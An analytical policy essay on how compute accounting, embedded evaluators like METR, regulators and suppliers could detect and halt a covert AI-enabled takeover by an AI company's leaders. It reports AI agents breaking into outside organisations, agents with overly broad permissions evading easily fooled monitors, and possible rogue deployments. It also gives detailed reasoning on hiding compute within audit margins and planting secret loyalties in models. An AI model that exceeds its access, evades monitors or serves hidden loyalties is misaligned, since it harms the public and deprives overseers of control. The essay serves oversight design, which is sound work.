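One measurement uses a scale developed by Epoch AI to grade how much of Anthropic's AI research its model Claude does. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026, Reuters) reports that in August Claude led 26% of the work, up from 1% in March, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

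About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and software screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions in one month, the software blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Software did nearly all the oversight, since people reviewed only about 50 cases a week (박정환 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary).

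Anthropic examined its compute use for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for AI-led research. Soni notes that these figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work that advanced both safety and capability as capability work.

No outsider had been able to see figures like these before, but publishing them is not enough to confirm them. 박정환 describes what confirming each one would require. For the research index, companies would have to agree on a common method, and a third party or another company's model would have to check the AI model that does the grading. For the oversight figures, Anthropic would have to publish how often its monitors catch known misbehaviour and let independent testers attack the monitors. For the compute shares, it would have to publish its definitions and let someone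 rerun the sorting on a random sample of jobs. An outsider should also choose which week is measured, since a company could choose a flattering one.

Outside checks matter more if AI is reliably obedient. Anthropic's figures rely on software to grade, screen and sort, and much of that software is AI. An AI that does exactly what the company's leaders want will produce accurate figures only if the leaders want accurate figures.

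The measurements also sort work by what it contributes to, without recording who ordered it. A chief executive who used Claude to plan a takeover would add only slightly to the company's internal use. Monitors that look for agents exceeding their instructions might never flag this, because the agents would be following instructions.

### A fortnightly account of every chip

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose replacing such snapshots with regular, audited accounts of how companies use their compute. The purpose is to let companies that agree to slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers check each other's compliance. An investigator would learn more about a power grab from the same records than from anything the law now requires.

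Each company would first log all its compute, measured in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip), in a database. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chips, time, code and data, and link to any agent that started it and any agents it started. The entry for internal inference would list the key that identifies the user, the model, the amount of text processed and usually a transcript, and link to any research jobs that resulted. Entries for monitoring software would link to the work it monitored.

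Next, the company would convert its mixed chips into a single unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new racks that staff had not yet switched on.

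It would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an example for a company that has not slowed down:

| Category | Share of compute | In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 640,000 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 190,000 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 20,000 |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 40,000 |
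| Other research and development | 4% | 40,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 |

In a second example, for a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% and customers take 51%.

The published account would also explain the company's methods and estimate the error. It would describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. A third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure, and the account would list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

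The random draw is a good test for large projects. Suppose a private project used 1% of the fleet and the company filed it under other research, where it would make up a quarter of the category. The chance that 30 draws included it at least once would be about

1 − 0.75^30 ≈ 99.98%.

If the project used a tenth as much compute, the chance would fall to about 53%. Even if the project were drawn, the company would only have to describe it, and a plotter would describe it as something dull. The auditor would need to check the description against the code and transcripts.

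Some transcripts would be missing because, under "zero data retention", a company keeps no record of what the user and the model wrote. Dean and Larsen's log allows for this in internal use as well as customers' use. If an executive obtained that setting for his own account, the log would show only a key, the model's name and the quantity of text. Honest staff handling legal or personnel matters might want the same privacy, so a missing transcript is weak evidence of wrongdoing. An auditor could still ask why a senior person needed several thousand chips for unrecorded work.

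Dean and Larsen designed their scheme to catch companies that pass off capabilities research as something harmless. A plotter running a finished model has no reason to do that, and could instead label his project capabilities research. It would then be hidden in a category with 640,000 chips, and the published sample would never include it. A real slowdown would make this harder. If capabilities research were capped at 20% of compute, his project would take scarce chips from researchers who wanted them, and they would be more likely to ask where the chips had gone.

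The scheme also needs someone to face penalties if the figures are false. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They accept that executives could still lie and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge, but they expect a chief executive and board who had to stand behind the figures to check them carefully. This argument is most persuasive when the plotter is below the top, because everyone above that person has a motive to check the figures. If the plotter is the chief executive, only the board, finance staff and auditor have that motive.

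### How large is a 6% error?

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry mainly that a company could use undeclared compute elsewhere or file work in the wrong category. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. They did not audit a company to reach this figure, so the real error could be larger.

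Undeclared compute is the more basic of the two problems, since an auditor cannot correctly break down a firm's compute use if the total is wrong. Some developers rent most of their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what each one uses, not what it owns. Rental contracts would give an auditor an independent total, but the public rarely sees them. In early November, Strauss and O'Reilly complained in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that Anthropic had not yet filed its compute contracts with its share prospectus, although securities rules call for them. An auditor with a right to see those contracts could add up what Anthropic had bought from each supplier.

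Even if the total is right and the 6% holds, the remainder is large. Take a company with a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and read the 6% as a share of its whole fleet. That is 60,000 chips, which at the useful speed assumed throughout perform

60,000 × 8×10^14 = 4.8×10^19 operations a second.

They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days, which is less than the time covered by two fortnightly reports. Or they could run AI workers. If each worker needed 10^15 operations a second, the middle of the range of estimates for a human brain, the chips could run 48,000 of them. The number depends heavily on that assumption:

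| Operations per second for one AI worker | Workers on 60,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.8 million |
| 10^14 | 480,000 |
| 10^15 | 48,000 |
| 10^16 | 4,800 |
| 10^17 | 480 |

These workers would work all 168 hours of the week, so 480 of them would put in as many hours as about 2,000 people working 40 hours a week. Even the bottom row is equivalent to a sizeable staff for hacking, research on opponents or political planning, and the top row is equivalent to a workforce as big as a large country's civil service. These figures still assume brain-like efficiency.

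A plotter would probably gain more from running AI workers than from a training run, since someone using a small slice of the company's chips could not keep pace with its researchers. The plotter could instead use the hidden chips to refine the company's best model for private use, perhaps planting a secret loyalty, and then run many copies of it. The slice would be least useful for anything that needs a great deal of compute at once, such as running AI across a national economy, but by that stage the attempt would no longer be secret.

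Random errors in the reports tend to cancel out over time. If each report were off by about 6% in either direction, for unrelated reasons, the average over a year's 26 reports would be off by only about 1.2%. A hidden project would push every report in the same direction, so its effect would remain in the average. Auditors should therefore look for discrepancies that keep the same sign, even small ones.

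The same percentage error can also hide more chips each year as fleets grow. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world's total through 2026. If a company reached the 100 million H100-equivalents that Davidson and colleagues imagine for 2030, 6% of its fleet would be six million chips, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in under six hours. To limit a hidden project in today's million-chip fleet to 1,000 AI workers, each running at 10^15 operations a second, an audit would have to measure compute to within about 0.13%, nearly 50 times more accurately than Dean and Larsen hope for.

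The audit is still useful, because without it a chief executive could divert half the firm's chips and publish whatever breakdown of their use he liked. An audited chief executive has to keep the project below the margin of error and label it plausibly every two weeks. But sorting chip-hours into categories will not find a small project, so someone has to look at the work itself.

### What embedded outsiders have seen

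An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with employee-like access. The evaluator can read documents, question staff and compare the company's private statements with what it publishes. METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI called in after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, has done more of this work publicly than anyone else.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, with its unedited chain of reasoning, and answered detailed questions about internal use and monitoring. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), any company could have withdrawn without explanation,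 and METR would have treated it as never having taken part.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. David Rein, a METR tester who worked inside Anthropic, found that agents had overly broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside monitoring and that the monitors were easy to fool, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. He also found that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

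Rein found unmonitored cloud jobs, which matters for compute accounting because a log that misses some jobs can't account for all the compute used. Anthropic reported 100% monitoring coverage for August. It may have closed the gap by then, or its figure may cover a narrower set of systems than Rein examined. Someone inside the company with the right access could find out quickly, but readers can't tell from the published figure.

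Later in the year, METR studied a single company in more depth. Anthropic invited it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) reports. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw training compute for each area of work, test scores for unreleased models, staffing data and forecasts for a future model. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

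METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. An observer who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed most of the acceleration.

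The public can check little of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

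That is a serious reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, who follows these reports closely, wanted fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the report at all. The arrangement is workable for a question about speed, because a reader who trusts METR can rely on its conclusion. It would work poorly for misuse by company leaders, since those with the power to redact would include the people under suspicion.

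METR's access exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, which METR read, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

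The difference was small, and nobody has suggested that it concealed a plot. But embedded evaluators exist to find this sort of difference, and counting chips would not have revealed it. METR has also been willing to criticise a host in public. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

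### Rogue models and rogue owners

These reviews examined the dangers posed by AI models rather than by the people who own them. In posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR states that its four-company report "focuses on risks from AI agents intentionally causing harm". The November assessment measured research speed. An earlier one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed whether Claude models might take harmful actions on their own. The work METR lists on its website is mostly about what AI can do, how people might lose control of it, and how well companies monitor their agents.

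METR's definition of a rogue deployment also leaves out agents controlled by a firm's own leader, because it describes agents running without people's knowledge. A chief executive who sets a thousand agents to work for himself knows about them and has the authority to approve them. An evaluator checking for agents running without permission would correctly report none.

Successful alignment would widen this gap. METR looks at whether models have the means, motive and opportunity to act on their own. If developers learned to build models with no motives of their own, an honest evaluator would report that this risk had fallen, even though the risk from an owner had risen.

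Some of the same evidence would still serve both purposes. METR has seen non-public information on internal use, compute by type of work and the weaknesses of monitoring systems. A monitor that an agent can evade is one that an executive's agents can evade too. To look for misuse by leaders, evaluators would mainly have to change their questions:

- Who can use a model without its safeguards, and who approved each person?
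- Which internal accounts keep no transcripts?
- Which large jobs have no owner outside the executive's own office?
- Has anyone overridden a limit on access, and did they give a reason?

Outsiders would also need to question staff without their managers present, since an engineer who has noticed something odd may not know that it matters.

The terms on which evaluators get access are harder to change than the questions they ask. Companies have let METR in voluntarily, on terms that allowed them to remove evidence or, in the four-company exercise, to withdraw without public notice. A firm planning a covert power grab would decline, or agree and show the evaluators only an ordinary part of its business. In discussing its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

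Anthropic has said it will embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. Using several organisations helps because an executive would have to mislead or exclude all of them. But the evaluators' access would be limited to roughly what internal teams have, so if the company's own risk staff cannot read the chief executive's sessions, the evaluators cannot either.

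### What each tool shows about intentions

| Tool | Who produces the evidence | What it could show about an owner's intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and power records | Suppliers and utilities | Nothing directly; they show how much he could do |
| Published compute shares | The company | A large shift towards internal use, which honest firms also make |
| Audited workload logs | The company, with an auditor checking samples | Who ran which model, how much and, where transcripts exist, for what purpose |
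| Tests of a model | The company supplies the model | Whether it would help with a coup; a secret loyalty may escape detection |
| Embedded evaluators | Company systems, documents and staff | Unusual access, overridden limits and differences between private and public accounts |

The tools that are hardest for a firm to falsify reveal the least about its intentions. A power company that knows nothing of a plot has no reason to lie about the firm's electricity use, but no one can tell from its meter readings whether the firm is running a private campaign or a chemistry experiment. Transcripts come closest to revealing intentions, but the firm controls whether they exist.

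Auditors with access to transcripts would have to choose which ones to read. If they drew 100 sessions at random in proportion to compute, they would almost certainly pick at least one from a project using 6% of the company's compute. For a project using 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Even if they picked a session from the project, it might be about shipping costs and look harmless. It would be more effective to choose sessions by user. The number of people with unrestricted use of a company's best model should be small, and evaluators with their own AI tools could review every session those people ran. The company would have to give outsiders access to its leaders' most sensitive conversations, including legal advice and merger plans, and no company has announced that it will do this.

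## Who could act on a warning, and would there be time?

Suppose a company did open its leaders' conversations to outsiders, and an evaluator found the chief executive using an unreleased model to plan a takeover, on chips that the company's accounts listed as research. The evaluator could raise the alarm but could not switch anything off. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal state of frontier AI. Companies build the systems and decide how to use them, evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate within their own borders, but nothing connects the three. The paper uses the word "control" only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping it would still change the outcome. Compute reporting helps with detection, but whether anyone can challenge the decision and stop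 it in time depends on who gets the report.

### What each recipient could do next

| Who receives the warning | What they could lawfully do | Could they halt internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Read the summary; the attorney general could sue over a false or missing report | No |
| New York's Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Share the summary with other government bodies and write rules that require more reports | No |
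| Federal prosecutors | Investigate, seize evidence and bring charges | Only if they have evidence of a crime |
| European Commission | Demand documents, test the model, order corrective measures, restrict sales, impose fines | Doubtful if staff use the model only in America |
| The company's board | Dismiss the chief executive | Yes, unless he controls the board |
| The public | Stop buying, press politicians to act | No |

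The American fines are small compared with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which came to $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can ask a court to impose it. SB 53 does not forbid the plan itself, so the offence would be a false report or a broken promise in the company's published framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

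Neither state's law nor any federal AI law lets an official order a company to stop using its own model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A pause may well be simple to run, but an administration that ordered one without a new law would probably have to defend it in court. A pause on *improving* models would also not stop an executive from using the one he already had.

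Criminal law is the strongest existing tool. If prosecutors had evidence that the executive had hacked a government network, they could get a warrant, seize servers and arrest him. They would have much weaker grounds to act if he had only planted a secret loyalty in a model or asked one for political advice.

The European Commission has more formal power. In August 2026 its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained the right to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with €50 billion in annual sales could be fined €1.5 billion. That is a large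 fine, but the company would pay it only afterwards, and a ban on European sales would not affect a model that was never sold in Europe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks from cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). "Harmful manipulation" could plausibly include an executive using a model to manipulate politicians, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such a case. The AI Office runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

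The Commission's response to the summer's hacks gives some idea of how quickly it acts. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post in July, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, volunteered documents. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use.

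The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. That would be at least five months after the disclosure, even though both companies admitted the basic facts. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which some lawyers dispute. If the Commission won that argument, an executive could not escape the Act just by calling a private project research.

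### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

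- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

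The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

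The accord's protection against a company's own leaders depends almost entirely on the board committee. Controls against unintended hacking might not flag a model that the chief executive had told to hack, and the internal team works for him. An independent committee that heard directly from the outside auditor could dismiss the chief executive, which no American regulator could do. But Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect Meta's board.

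### The law Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

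Testing by government agencies, or by organisations they license, would become compulsory, and the government could block internal training and internal use as well as public releases. American law does not currently give the government this power to block. Amodei had been moving towards this position for some months. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to make testing mandatory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework was weaker. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that under it the government's testing centre could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released one if the centre missed its deadline.

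Amodei's list of risks covers biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". A takeover by a company's leaders would have to fall under the last category, so Congress would do better to name that risk explicitly. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. That process is needed because an administration could otherwise block models to punish a company it disliked, but hearings and appeals take time.

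Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally. These assessments would alert officials to a new model but not to a new use of an old one. The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model works on its successors. Like Patel's 90-day rule, this would not restrict other uses of the model. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

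The bill's chances depend on a Congress that Democrats will control from January. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Cohen thinks it is possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate after seeing the results of doing nothing.

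### Who could cut a company off

A company that defied regulators would still need chips, electricity, money and customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain that has no single owner and runs from the model to the compute, the applications and the organisations that deploy them. They see this as an opportunity because the parties at each link can act alone. Cloud providers, insurers, investment funds and customers could refuse to deal with a developer that rejected outside supervision, without waiting for a law.

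A cloud provider could act fastest. SpaceX could in principle disconnect the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1, if the contract allowed it. But providers have strong reasons to hesitate. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic signed compute deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A provider that cut off such a customer would lose the income, and might face a large claim for damages if the warning proved false. A provider that also develops AI could use weak evidence as a pretext to cripple a competitor. Cloud providers also can't cut off a company that runs its AI in its own data centers, as Google and Meta mostly do.

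Chip suppliers can refuse new orders, but the chips they have already delivered keep running. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in 2025. If a company growing at that rate lost its supply, its fleet after four months would be smaller than planned by

1 − 1 ÷ 4^(4/12) ≈ 37%,

and after a year by 75%. That is a serious threat to a plan that needs a year of growth. It would do little to stop someone who intended to act within weeks using chips he already had.

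A utility could cut the power, but it would normally need legal grounds, and a site with its own gas turbines could keep running. The armed forces and other government customers could, more simply, refuse to buy. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that governments ask every supplier who inside the company can stop a system and who outside the company does the checking. That would help most against secret loyalties.

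These organisations are also the least likely to receive the warning. A cloud provider sees how much a customer spends but not what the work is for, and it does not receive the confidential summaries that go to California. One remedy would be a contract under which the developer accepts an outside supervisor and the provider suspends service if the supervisor asks. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such a contract would be weakest when it was most needed, because a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Suppliers who agreed to boycott a developer could also face legal challenges under competition law. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between AI developers are legally difficult and would need government support.

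### How much time there would be

A warning is useful only if

time until the next report + time to understand it + time to decide + time for the order to take effect

is less than the time the plotter still needs. AI research that runs itself could shorten the last of these dramatically. In the scenario to which Davidson gave a 40% chance, three years' progress in the first four months of fully automated research, the average pace would be nine times the ordinary one:

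36 months of progress ÷ 4 months = 9.

A quarterly report written at the start of that period would be 27 months of progress out of date when the next one arrived. A milder case is already happening, as METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice the earlier pace.

Interpreting a report also takes time. OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. This took about two months even with full access to the company's systems, and the agents were not working for a chief executive who wanted to keep them secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat this delay as typical, but it is a reasonable one to test the reporting schedules against.

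| Reporting schedule | Longest gap between reports | Progress in that gap at twice the ordinary pace | Progress at nine times the pace | The same, plus two months to understand the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 3 months | 6 months | 27 months | All 36 months the estimate covers |
| Every two weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 months | 22 months |
| Live monitoring, checked daily | 1 day | 2 days | 9 days | 18 months |

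Reports every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, would be a large improvement on quarterly ones. Live monitoring adds little while officials take two months to interpret the data. If they could do that in a week, the figure in the last column would fall to about six months for two-weekly reports and two months for live monitoring. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore hire people who can read the data, and give them capable AI tools, before paying for a live feed.

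These figures assume a steady pace, and Davidson's estimate leaves a 60% chance that progress would be slower. Progress in software also doesn't translate directly into progress on a coup, because a plotter still has to persuade officers, sell software to the military or find a way into its networks. Selling secretly loyal software to an army could take years, which would give even a slow authority time to act, but a cyberattack on weapons already in service might leave only days.

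Authorities can save time by deciding in advance what they will do. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to decide during a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. An outside supervisor, paid from a common fund and whom the chief executive could not dismiss, could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

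To catch private use of an existing model, the supervisor would need another trigger, such as the company giving any individual unlogged use of its best model or moving more than a set number of chips to a project that only a few people can see. The company would then have to justify the arrangement before continuing it.

Even a supervisor with clear powers may not use them. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, after the Swiss regulator had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers but never its strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse as evidence against their own proposal, which rests largely on analogies with banking, aviation and other fields. Three of them also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

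### Visibility can help the wrong people

Confidential reports give power mostly to the executive branch officials who read them. A legislature, a court or a rival company may never find out that something is wrong. A government may also depend on the company it is supposed to watch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments use the systems of companies they regulate, and that some also earn investment returns and taxes from those companies. An official who wanted the company's help might use evidence of a secret project to bargain with the company.

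Secrecy about rules can favour the largest companies. The Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release by 1 August 2026, but previewed it only to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. When only the leading companies can read a rule, it is harder for rivals who might restrain them to catch up.

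Companies can also shape what outsiders measure. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not design its own regulation. He is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company, and argues that if they earn the same, somebody with a stake in the company is probably paying them. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

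His argument about pay is persuasive, but he may underrate what evaluators can do without legal powers, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments. His point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, so it could stop. Amodei's November proposal to make the evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer partly answers this. Paying them from a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, would address his concern about pay.

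The best reply to the worry about who reads the reports is to send them to several bodies that do not answer to the same person. Suppose each body that received a warning had a 40% chance of acting on it. One body would leave a 60% chance that nothing happened, and three independent bodies would leave

0.6^3 ≈ 22%.

The figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the bodies are independent. Two federal agencies that report to the same president might behave almost like one. California's attorney general, the European Commission and a congressional committee with members from both parties would be a better set, although adding recipients also raises the chance of a leak to competitors or foreign spies.

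Companies could make part of each report public. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contents of important decision records can be secret, but their existence never should be. Under the same rule for compute, a company would publish its total number of chips and the share it uses internally, with supplier records to back up the total. It would also publish how many projects it had withheld details about, with a reason and an end date for each. Regulators would see the logs behind those figures. A chief executive's private project would then appear in public as another withheld entry, and several authorities could each ask to see it without first persuading the others.
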